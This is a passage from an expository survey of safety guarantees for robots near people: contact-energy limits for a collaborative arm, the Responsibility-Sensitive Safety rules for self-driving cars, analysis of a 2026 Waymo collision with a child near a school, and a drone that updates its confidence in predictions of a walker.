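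Permitting contact also complicates the induction, because an arm that has stopped may still be pressing somebody's hand against a table. SARA shield limits the initial impact, which the standard defines as the first half-second, and leaves sustained pressure to a separate reaction system. In the team's tests, that system used a force sensor and reacted within 100 milliseconds. Stopping is therefore a fallback state for this arm only if the arm also releases whatever it has trapped.

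### Free and clamped contact

A hand that can move away absorbs less of the arm's energy than one pinned against a table. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the difference by treating the arm and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring between them that represents soft tissue. If they meet at relative speed v, the most energy the tissue has to store is

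E = ½ · m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H) · v²

The contact force stays within a limit F if the energy E stored in the tissue is at most F²/(2k), where k is the tissue's stiffness. The standard gives a hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg. When the 4.26 kg arm hits a hand that is free to move, the tissue stores about 12% of the arm's energy, and most of the rest stays in the movement of the arm and hand. A pinned hand behaves as if it were infinitely heavy, so its tissue stores all of the arm's energy. In this model, the arm can hit a free hand nearly three times as fast as a pinned one without exceeding the force limit.

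SARA shield's limits for a hand are below. The speeds are those at which a 4.26 kg arm would reach each limit.

| Shape that hits the hand | Clamped | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt surface | 0.49 J (0.48 m/s) | 0.49 J (0.48 m/s) |
| Wedge | 0.05 J (0.15 m/s) | 2.0 J (0.97 m/s) |
| Edge of a thin sheet | 0.11 J (0.23 m/s) | 0.9 J (0.65 m/s) |
| Pointed corner | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.42 m/s) |

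For sharp shapes, the permitted speed is about three to six times higher when the hand is free than when it is clamped. Thumm and colleagues cite safe forces up to 20 times higher, but the animal-tissue study they rely on, *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (Kirschner, Yang and colleagues, 2024), reports only that the masses and speeds causing injury were more than twice as high in free contact. It does not compare forces with the team's earlier clamping tests because the force sensors differed.

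SARA shield treats every possible contact as clamping unless it can rule clamping out. It can do so if the body part cannot reach the table or wall, if the gap between the arm and that surface is wider than the body part, or if every point on the arm's link is moving away from the surface. It checks every point, not just the nearest, because a tilting link can move away at one end while closing a gap at the other. The software applies similar checks to pairs of arm links that could pinch somebody between them. If two hands might be on top of each other, it adds their thicknesses together.

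The thicknesses are 95th-percentile values from a German table of body measurements. The team assumes that someone tells the system when an unusually large person is working nearby. That is easy to arrange for a regular crew, but a visitor could be missed.

### The 0.25 m/s rule

The final draft of ISO 10218-2 also offered a much simpler method, which treats any contact as safe if the robot moves slower than 0.25 m/s. Thumm and colleagues object that a heavy robot can exceed the force limits at that speed, and that the rule covers only blunt surfaces.

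At a given speed, the energy limits set a maximum effective mass for the arm. At 0.25 m/s, an arm exceeds the 0.49-joule limit for a clamped hand if its effective mass is above about 16 kg, and the 0.11-joule limit for a face if it is above about 3.5 kg. Kirschner and colleagues put the effective mass of a typical lightweight arm at 3 to 6 kg, so even some light robots would exceed the limit for a face. For a pointed corner against a clamped hand, the maximum is only about 0.6 kg.

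### How much faster the arm can work

To compare SARA shield with other methods, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people at a robot's workplace doing five tasks for three minutes each: stacking blocks, building towers, solving a puzzle, driving screws and assembling robot modules. The team then simulated an arm moving back and forth between two points on the same table, and measured how much of its planned motion it completed compared with an arm that had no safety system.

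| Method | Blunt gripper | Sharp gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last safe moment | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Earlier energy-based method, assuming people stand still | 83.4% | 80.4% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | 82.3% |
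| SARA shield | 92.6% | 92.5% |

The fairest comparison is with the arm that stops at the last safe moment, because both use the same reachability analysis and bound on human actions. Allowing gentle contact raises the score from 59% to 82%, and distinguishing free contact from clamping adds another ten points, so most of the gain comes from changing the failure set.

The last ten points are puzzling for the blunt gripper. The published blunt limits are the same for free and clamped contact on every body part, so distinguishing them should make no difference. The result for sharp grippers is easier to believe because their limits do differ.

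The arm stood still during the recordings, so the simulation could not capture how people react to a moving arm. The team also ran a real arm beside a person doing the same tasks, with the limits set for a pointed corner. SARA shield completed 93.7% of the planned motion and the last-moment stopping method completed 55.9%, both close to the simulated results. This suggests people's reactions had little effect on the results over a few minutes, though they might after months of working with the arm.

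### What the collision tests measured

The team also made the arm hit measuring equipment. For clamping, they used a certified device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts, and took 100 measurements across five body parts and four gripper shapes. None exceeded the force calculated from the energy limit. To make the software detect clamping, the researchers entered the position of the imaginary body part by hand, so they tested the speed control but not the tracking or classification.

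To test free contact, the arm struck a pendulum 145 times, with energy limits from 0.1 to 0.7 joules and pendulum masses from about 1 to 6 kg. The pendulum always received less energy than the limit, as measured by the height of its swing. By conservation of energy, the pendulum cannot receive more energy than the arm had, but Thumm and colleagues argue the reverse, that the arm cannot have had more energy than the pendulum received. A low swing could mean that the arm was slow enough or that energy was lost in the impact, and the team suspects some loss at higher speeds. The test is still useful, because the energy passed to a body matters more for injury than the energy left in the arm.

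### When a person moves into the arm

The guarantee holds only if the tracking system reports positions within a known error and delay, the arm follows its planned path closely, the software has the locations of the tables and walls, and no body part approaches faster than 1.6 m/s. Thumm and colleagues also assume, as most work on power and force limiting does, that nobody actively moves into a harmful contact.

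The last assumption fits poorly with the human model. The software allows for hand movement at 1.6 m/s in any direction when it works out where a hand could be, but it uses only the arm's own motion to calculate how hard the arm would hit that hand.

A blunt gripper has some margin for error because the software compares all of the arm's energy with the limit, although a free hand absorbs only part of it. In the two-mass model, a gripper moving at 0.48 m/s stays within the hand's limit of 0.49 joules as long as the hand approaches it at less than about 0.9 m/s. If the hand approaches at 1.6 m/s, its tissue has to store 1.1 joules, more than twice the limit. Even if the arm were at rest, the tissue would have to store about 0.7 joules. No controller can keep every contact within the limit if people may swing their hands into the robot at that speed, so any guarantee of this kind has to exclude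 some human behaviour.

Sharp tools have less room for error. Their free-contact limits already account for the target's recoil, but they come from tests in which the target was at rest. If a hand moves at 1.6 m/s towards a pointed corner approaching at 0.42 m/s, the two meet at about 2 m/s. In the lighter-hand series by Kirschner and colleagues, the corner cut no skin at speeds up to 0.5 m/s, but it cut skin in 54% of all impacts at speeds up to 2 m/s.

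### Where the injury limits come from

The injury data are the weakest of the proof's stated assumptions, because nobody can routinely check the injury limits on the workers they are meant to protect. An engineer can test the tracking system and the arm on site, and an employer can at least forbid people from running.

ISO sets the limits for blunt contact. Zanella and colleagues trace them partly to a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. ISO allows at least twice as much force for short impacts, and it carried the limits over unchanged into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) calls most of the limits preliminary because they rest on unverified data from the literature.

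Newer experiments suggest that some impact limits are too high. ISO allows 300 newtons on the upper arm. Behrens and colleagues struck volunteers with a padded pendulum and arrived at a limit of 115 newtons. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, tested 37 young men and obtained 272 newtons for a broad cylinder and 168 for a narrower edge. Part of the gap between the studies arises because Behrens and colleagues strapped the body part in place, while Han and colleagues left it free. Permitted energy rises with the square of the force limit, so at 115 newtons SARA shield's limit for the upper arm would fall from 1.5 to 0.22 joules, and the robot would have to move 62% more slowly.

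There is much less evidence for sharp shapes. For clamped contact, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, dropped weights onto pig claws 351 times and onto chicken drumsticks 117 times. They tested each condition only three times and drew no statistical conclusions. A pointed corner cut chicken skin at an average of 78 newtons and pig skin at 496. SARA shield uses the pig results. Skin on the back of a human hand is thicker than chicken skin and within the thickness range of pig skin, but slaughterhouses heat-treat pig skin, which makes it tougher.

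For free contact, the other Kirschner study used 720 pendulum impacts on pigs' feet and claws, which represented human hands and fingers. Dead tissue cannot reliably show bruising. SARA shield also applies the results to the upper arm and chest. The results are a reasonable start where almost nothing existed before, but a proof that depends on them is only as reliable as the similarity between a pig's foot and the human body part in question, such as the chest.

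### Who decides how much pain is acceptable

Behrens and colleagues say the ISO specification forbids even slight injuries and any contact beyond the onset of pain. But they set their own limits at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, where about three in four people already feel some pain. In doing so, they followed the standard's practice for one type of pinching.

The average also hides differences between people. In the model that Behrens and colleagues fitted to their data, a blunt impact of 115 newtons on the upper arm is painful for about nine in ten women and just over half of men. Behrens and colleagues based their proposed limits on a workforce that is 70% male, so a factory that employs mostly women would need lower limits to give its workers the same protection.

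There is also a case for higher limits. Behrens and colleagues expect pain-based limits to make robots slow, and cite early findings that bruising or swelling takes about three times as much force as pain. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a study of 40 men, found that average pain thresholds ranged from 24 to 107 newtons across the body, while the most the men could bear ranged from 90 to 430 newtons. Workers might accept an occasional sore arm in return for a robot that does the heavy lifting, but they are less likely to accept it if it happens every hour.

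SARA shield mixes the two standards of harm. Its limits for blunt shapes aim to prevent pain, while its free-contact limits for sharp shapes aim to prevent broken skin. As a result, the limits allow a wedge to hit a free hand with four times as much energy as a blunt surface, which is hard to justify.

ISO committees now set the general limits, the company installing a robot assesses the particular workplace, and researchers use their own judgement on anything these don't cover. Experiments can be used to estimate how many people a given impact would hurt, but not to decide how many is acceptable. The workers who share a table with the arm should have a say in what is acceptable, and they may disagree with one another.

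## Cars that assume other road users behave reasonably

A factory can train its workers and forbid them to run, but nobody has that control over the people on a city street, many of whom are driving cars themselves. To guarantee safety there, engineers have to leave out many of the things other people could physically do. The best-known attempt uses rules of conduct to decide which actions to cover, so the self-driving car guards against anything a reasonable driver or pedestrian might do, but little else.

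### Why physical limits are too wide

A self-driving car that had to guarantee no oncoming driver could swerve into it could never pass oncoming traffic on an ordinary two-lane road. If two cars approach each other at 20 m/s each (45 mph), they might pass with 1.5 metres between them. A car that swerves with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² crosses that gap in just under 0.9 seconds, and in that time the two cars close 35 metres. Hard braking takes only about a third off the other car's speed before they meet.

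*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with other cars on every side. The car can't ensure that none of them drives into it. To avoid ever being in that position, it would have to stay in the parking lot. Stopping doesn't solve the problem either, since a lorry can hit a stationary car at full speed.

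The three researchers, then at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, also reject trying to prove a car is safe by letting it drive and counting its crashes. By their figures, human driving produces a fatal accident about once in a million hours. At 30 mph, a self-driving car would have to drive more than 30 million miles to show that it matches that rate, and 30 billion to show that it is a thousand times safer. Any change to its software would restart the count.

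Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, covered about 50 million miles without a driver between 2021 and 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found no fatal crash of a highly automated car in the federal reports for that period. This is encouraging, but at the rate above, an average human driver would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of having no fatal crash over 50 million miles.

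The Mobileye team's alternative is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care. This legal principle requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS starts from five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way when others fail to give it, be careful where you cannot see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The team then turns these rules into distances and required responses that a computer can check.

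### Keeping a safe distance

The simplest case has one car following another. The worst reasonable thing the front driver can do is brake hard without warning. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and may even be speeding up during it, before it brakes to a halt. The gap must be at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during its response time, b is the least braking it will then apply, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. (If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.)

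Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car travels 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s. It needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The front car travels 25 metres while it stops, so the gap must be at least 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

Of these quantities, B is the human action bound, and the gap depends on it as follows:

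| Hardest braking expected from the front car | Required gap | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 48.2 m | 2.4 s |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | 2.8 s |
| 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | 3.1 s |
| No limit | 81.5 m | 4.1 s |

If B has no limit, the rear car has to treat every moving car ahead as if it were already stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say traffic could not flow normally under that assumption. They describe the choice of B as a trade-off between usefulness and soundness, meaning how rarely the assumption fails in practice.

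If a car assumes the driver in front will brake at no more than 6 m/s², and that driver brakes at 8 m/s², the proof no longer applies. In the worst case the formula allows for, the rear car hits the front one at about 8 m/s (18 mph). If the rear car instead holds its speed during the response time, it stops with three metres to spare. Pessimistic assumptions about the rear car can therefore hide an optimistic one about the driver in front, and a team that tests only well-behaved software might not notice the error.

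Faster reactions and stronger brakes also shorten the required gap far more than assuming that other drivers will brake more gently. A car that responds in half a second and always brakes at 6 m/s² or more needs a gap of only 22 metres, even if it assumes the car in front could brake at 8 m/s².

When the gap falls below d, the situation counts as dangerous and the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than a for ρ seconds, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof that it never hits the front car is by induction, much like the proof for the factory arm's braking manoeuvres. Each dangerous period begins with a gap large enough for the required braking to prevent a collision, and ends either with a safe gap or with the car at rest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that this car-following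 rule prevents collisions along the lane.

RSS treats sideways movement the same way, and a collision can happen only if both distances are unsafe at once. The car works out its proper response to each road user separately and obeys the strictest limit. This keeps the computation small, and the team designed the rules so that the separate limits never contradict one another. For example, the rules don't require a car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, because it might also have to brake for the car in front.

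### Never to blame

RSS guarantees that the car will never cause a crash. This is weaker than guaranteeing that it will never be in one, because the failure set includes only collisions in which the car broke the rules. The Mobileye team therefore narrowed the failure set by who was at fault, rather than by how hard the contact was, as the factory arm's designers did.

If everybody follows the rules, the two promises coincide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collision can occur in that case, which they call "utopia". On real roads some people break the rules, so a car can follow RSS and still hit somebody. In one of their examples, a pedestrian waits at a zebra crossing with a red light. The car has a green light, so it may drive at normal speed on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay put. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to brake, the car must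 brake. If they step out too late for that, the car hits them but bears no responsibility under RSS.

A crash can even happen when neither vehicle in the collision is clearly at fault. For example, a car on a motorway swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle. The driver behind had kept a safe distance and was entitled to expect the car in front to slow down first, but now hits the stationary vehicle. The driver who swerved is the only one who broke the rules, and was not involved in the collision.

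Drivers rely on such assumptions, and the courts broadly accept them. But the promise protects the manufacturer better than the pedestrian. RSS partly addresses this by requiring a car to try to avoid collisions that others are causing, by braking or swerving, as long as the manoeuvre doesn't break its duties to anybody else, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will succeed.

### People the car cannot see

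A car can begin a proper response only once it detects somebody. RSS starts by requiring the car to assume that any spot it can't see may contain a road user moving at any possible speed. On its own, this requirement would stop a car from ever pulling out of a side road when a building blocks its view, because somebody could always be coming fast enough to make it unsafe.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car ignore "unreasonable" situations. It may assume that hidden road users do not exceed certain speeds, which depend on the place on the map, the layout of the road and who has priority. It may also ignore situations that could arise only if somebody had already broken the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the speed assumption to a child behind a parked car, and conclude that the car may assume a hidden pedestrian will not jump out.

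This fits poorly with how RSS treats visible pedestrians. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority and cars must be cautious around them. Cars must leave half a metre around a person standing in the road, to allow for a step in any direction. If someone is running at 10 km/h, cars should not enter the runner's path within about 15 metres. (The RSS method gives only about 5 metres with the stated parameters, so the 15-metre figure looks like a slip.) A child about to run out from behind a van gets none of this protection until the car can see her.

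Several robotaxi crashes have involved road users hidden from view. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), which develops a planner for roads with limited visibility, describes two Waymo crashes in San Francisco. In October 2023, a Waymo car collided with a car hidden by a city bus, and in February 2024 another hit a cyclist who had been behind a delivery truck. The official reports assign no fault, and no human driver involved avoided the collisions either.

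### Who decides what is reasonable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the numbers, because these determine what drivers may expect of one another. Standards bodies have so far done part of this.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published its standard 2846 in April 2022. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a developer must consider in each of a set of traffic scenarios. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) explains the idea by contrasting a driver who expects a pedestrian to jump into the road at any moment with one who passes the pedestrian relying on experience of what is "reasonably foreseeable".

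The standard specifies which assumptions developers should make, but they still need to choose numerical values for them. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied its method to recorded driving and expressed the results as limits on other road users' motion. IEEE (2024) added guide 3321, on choosing values to suit the context and updating them as a situation develops. Adjusting the values matters for hidden pedestrians, because a child running out from between cars is much easier to foresee outside a school at half past eight in the morning than on the same street at midnight.

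UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane-keeping systems in Europe, instead compares the system with a human driver. Where the regulation has no specific rule, the system must minimise risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. The regulation does specify distances for normal following. Lexploria's copy of the text gives a minimum of 26.7 metres at 60 km/h, whereas the RSS formula, with B = 8 m/s² and the other values above, would require about 44 metres.

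The regulation describes two mathematical models of the careful driver for use in simulations. They cover three motorway situations: a car cutting in, a car leaving the lane to reveal a slower one ahead, and a car ahead braking. None of these situations involves a pedestrian.

In the "competent and careful driver" model, the driver ignores a car in the next lane until it strays more than 37.5 centimetres from the middle of that lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The Fuzzy Safety Model predicts the other car's path and brakes in proportion to the danger, gently at first.

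In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in abruptly. The recordings came from an American study that had put cameras and radar in volunteers' cars. The researchers removed the real driver's braking from each recording and let the model brake instead.

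| | Competent and careful driver | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the model braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Median timing against the real driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Without any braking, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a crash, and the first model failed to prevent one in eight of those. None of the real drivers crashed, partly because the researchers selected near-crashes, but crashes made up less than 0.5% of the incidents they selected from. The drivers weren't an elite group either, since two-thirds of them were under 35. The Fuzzy Safety Model was too cautious. In five cases it braked more than two seconds before the human driver did, and once it reacted to a car that was still two lanes away.

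Olleja and colleagues conclude that neither model represents a competent and careful driver. A regulator may excuse crashes that an ordinary person would have avoided if it uses the late-braking model, or blame a machine for crashes that nobody could have prevented if it uses the early-braking model. This is discouraging because a car in full view on a motorway is one of the simpler problems in the field.

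### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

The question of reasonable caution arose in practice when a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 on a Friday morning. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major accidents in the United States, describes the crash in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), based on the facts as it understood them on 3 March.

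The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left and drove north, empty, at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and quickly crossed the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but struck her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

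The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds.

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Since energy rises with the square of speed, that impact would have carried more than five times as much energy.

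The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, opened an investigation five days after the collision. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given how close it was to a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians around. It also plans to examine how the cars are meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether they keep to speed limits, and what this car did after the impact.

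Neither agency appears to have published findings on the collision since the safety board's March statement, which gives no probable cause. NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November, but that query concerns how they behave around school buses (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

### The driver in Waymo's comparison

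Waymo calls its modelled human driver NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". The model puts this driver in the car's place. Once the danger comes into view, the driver brakes after a human reaction time, and the model calculates the speed at impact. The standard is demanding in one respect, because the driver is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and many real drivers would do worse.

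Critics say the comparison starts too late. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the model covers only what happens after the child becomes visible and leaves out whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously. He thinks a careful human would have slowed down amid the chaos of a school drop-off. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that such a driver might have taken another route, and points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, asks Waymo to release the video, which would help show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

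Leonora Camner of Santa Monica Families for Safe Streets defended the car in Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*, saying that distracted and speeding humans are the bigger threat to children and that more Waymo cars, together with better street design, would make the streets safer. But the Teamsters union, whose members include drivers, called for the state to suspend Waymo's permit.

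Waymo's figures provide a test of Koopman's point. Braking distance depends on the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds. The braking that slowed the car from 17 mph to 6 mph would therefore have brought it to a stop from √(17² − 6²), or just under 16 mph. A car that kept to the 15 mph limit for another 40 feet would probably have stopped before it reached her.

The modelled human can also make up for slow reactions by approaching more slowly. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², hitting at 14 mph instead of 6 mph corresponds to braking about a quarter of a second later. Assuming the car took 0.1 seconds to react, a human with that extra delay could have stopped in the same distance from about 12 mph. These estimates use rounded figures and don't reconstruct the crash, but they suggest that an ordinary driver approaching slowly would have done better than a faster-reacting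 car at 17 mph.

Koopman's standard has its own weakness, because nobody has quantified how fast careful people drive past a queue of cars outside a school. If most of them drive at 20 mph, Waymo's car was more careful than they are, and the complaint is really that everyone should slow down. Waymo could help settle this by publishing the speeds its cars have recorded for human drivers near schools at drop-off time.

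### A speed that guarantees stopping

A car can protect hidden pedestrians without knowing whether anyone is there. It has to drive slowly enough to be at rest by the time a person who has just come into view could enter its path. If that takes T seconds, the car reacts after a delay δ and its brakes slow it at b, then the highest safe speed is

v = b(T − δ)

Suppose a child runs at 3 m/s from between two parked cars into the path of a car passing 1.5 metres away. The car has half a second to stop. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², it can do so only from 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 m/s (about 7 mph) or less. It would have to stay that slow past every gap that could hide a child, because its sensors can't detect which gaps do. Even then, the guarantee is only passive safety, meaning that the car will have stopped before any collision.

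The result is very sensitive to the time available:

| Time before the child enters the car's path | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3.2 m/s (7 mph) |
| 0.75 s | 5.2 m/s (12 mph) |
| 1 s | 7.2 m/s (16 mph) |
| 1.5 s | 11.2 m/s (25 mph) |

*OnCue* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested driving software on simulated pedestrians who emerge from out of view. A simple planner hit the pedestrian in all 16 tests with half a second of warning, and in at most 20% of those with 1.5 seconds or more. Such short warnings were rare in the traffic the tests represent, and the planner's collision rate in the pedestrian tests was only 6.5% when each kind of case was weighted by how often it occurs.

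A car can gain time by moving over as well as by slowing down. In the example above, another 75 centimetres of clearance from the parked cars gives the car an extra quarter of a second and raises its limit from 7 to 12 mph. Moving over has no drawback on a wide street, but the car has to slow down where the road is narrow or someone is coming the other way.

In RSS, how fast a car may pass a spot where a pedestrian could be hidden depends on one parameter, the maximum speed at which that pedestrian could reasonably move towards the road. If this is set to zero, the car can pass at the speed limit, but at 3 m/s it has to drive very slowly. RSS allows different values for different places, so its users could choose the higher value near schools at certain hours and the lower one elsewhere. Software that infers what a pedestrian intends can't replace this parameter, because it has to detect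 the pedestrian first.

### What caution costs

Driving 100 metres at 7 mph takes 31 seconds, against 13 seconds at 17 mph. The extra 18 seconds matters little if the limit applies only past one school for half an hour each morning. Applying it on every street with parked cars would lengthen a five-kilometre trip from about seven minutes at 25 mph to 26 minutes, and hardly anyone would take a robotaxi. So 7 mph seems reasonable beside a queue of cars letting out children, but far too slow as a general rule.

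Approaching more slowly helps even when it doesn't guarantee that the car can stop in time. In the half-second example, a car that approaches at 17 mph is still doing about 10 mph when the child enters its path, while one that approaches at 12 mph has slowed to 5 mph. Approaching at 12 mph gives up the guarantee of stopping and accepts a small risk of a gentle collision, as the designers of the touching robot arm did. But nobody has a table of energy limits for children hit by cars, and few people would be willing to compile one.

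Teoh and colleagues at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found evidence against the common objection that cautious cars get hit from behind. They compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often and ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often.

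The second figure counts against the objection, but not decisively. The sample is small: IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the total at 64 driverless crashes of every type. The researchers also had to judge from written descriptions which incidents people would have reported. And the study covers how Waymo's cars normally drive, whereas a car doing 7 mph on a 25 mph street might provoke the driver behind into doing something foolish. But a slow car has less need to brake suddenly, and the RSS following distance exists to guard against sudden braking.

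Waymo seems to have found that its cars can be too cautious. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes cars that now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would, and cites one report of a car that slowed at an intersection but did not fully stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned in 2017 that overly defensive cars would confuse other drivers and block traffic.

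A car's caution might also cause an interaction-driven shift, if pedestrians learn that a robotaxi always stops and step out in front of it whenever they like. This is plausible, but good measurements of how often people do it are hard to find, and making cars less careful because of it would be premature. The concern is also weak near a school, because a nine-year-old hurrying to class is unlikely to be thinking about a car's braking policy, and an adult who steps in front of a car doing 7 mph mostly just delays it.

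## A drone that doubts its own prediction of a walker

The rules a self-driving car follows set in advance which actions it must guard against. A robot that can watch somebody for a few seconds can instead predict where they are going, check the prediction against each step, and keep further away when the prediction is wrong. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) develops this idea for a small drone flying through a room where somebody is walking.

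The team models the person's movement as a probability distribution and accepted a 1% chance of collision in its tests. The drone's planned route has a top speed of 0.25 m/s, while the person walks at about 1 m/s or stands still. The team assumes that the person ignores the drone, a simplification that fails once people react to it.

### People as noisy goal-seekers

The drone's software assumes that the person wants to reach a known place, such as a door, by the shortest route. It gives each possible step a value Q, which is minus the length of the shortest walk to the goal that starts with that step. If the goal is far away, starting with a one-metre step sideways makes the walk about a metre longer than starting with a step straight ahead, and starting with a step backwards makes it two metres longer. Only the differences matter, so the values for stepping ahead, sideways and backwards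 can be written as 0, −1 and −2.

People don't always take the shortest route. A noisily rational model therefore makes better steps more likely without ruling out the others:

P(step) = e^(βQ) / (sum of e^(βQ) over all possible steps)

With β at zero, every step is equally likely. As β grows, the person almost always takes the best one.

| Step | Value Q | Probability if β = 10 | Probability if β = 0.05 |
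|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 0 | 99.995% | 35.0% |
| Sideways | −1 | 0.0045% | 33.3% |
| Away from the goal | −2 | 0.0000002% | 31.7% |

Researchers usually call β the rationality coefficient. Fisac and colleagues instead interpret it as model confidence, meaning how well the model explains the person's current behavior. Somebody who walks around spilt coffee is behaving sensibly, but their steps look irrational if the drone's model doesn't include the spill.

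### What one sidestep does

The software's belief about β is a probability for each candidate value. The team used about ten values, but two are enough to show how the method works. After each step, the software applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each value's probability by the probability of the observed step under that value, then rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose the belief is 99% in β = 10 and 1% in β = 0.05, and the person steps sideways. The new belief in β = 10 is

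(0.99 × 0.000045) / (0.99 × 0.000045 + 0.01 × 0.333) ≈ 0.013

A single sideways step cuts the drone's confidence from 99% to 1.3%. The predicted chance that the next step is sideways too rises from 0.3% to 33%. The software applies the model repeatedly to predict later positions, and these now spread over much more of the room.

Confidence returns more slowly than it falls, which favours safety but takes some extra time. Each step towards the goal multiplies the odds on β = 10 by a little under three, so it takes nine steps to get back to 99%. For a similar model, Bansal and colleagues calculated that a robot that is 90% sure somebody is wandering at random needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90% sure that they are walking straight.

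The sudden collapse depends on the length of the step, though. If the software checks every ten centimetres, the three values are 0, −0.1 and −0.2, and one sidestep lowers the belief only from 99% to 98.6%. The person would have to move 1.5 metres sideways before the belief fell below 50%.

A long run of good predictions can also make the drone slow to doubt them. If the belief starts at 50% and the person takes 20 one-metre steps straight towards the goal, the drone will still be 96% confident after two sidesteps. To prevent this, Fisac and colleagues let the belief drift slowly back towards even odds between observations, so older steps count for less.

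### A worst-case box around the drone

The drone doesn't follow its planned route exactly. The planner treats it as a point that can change velocity instantly, but a real drone has to tilt before it can accelerate, and draughts push it about. The system handles this with FaSTrack, an earlier method that uses reachability analysis to compute a steering rule and a box around the planned position. The rule keeps the drone inside the box under any disturbance up to a stated size.

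The team defines a collision as the drone entering a 30-centimetre square centred on the person, at any height. For each point on a proposed route, the planner enlarges the square by the size of the box and adds up the predicted probability that the person will be inside it. If the total exceeds 1%, the planner rejects the point.

This division is sensible because engineers can test how far a drone strays from its route, so a worst-case bound is reasonable for that error. The probabilities then cover only the person. If the prediction is correct, the true chance of a collision at that moment is no higher than the total.

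### What the 1% threshold covers

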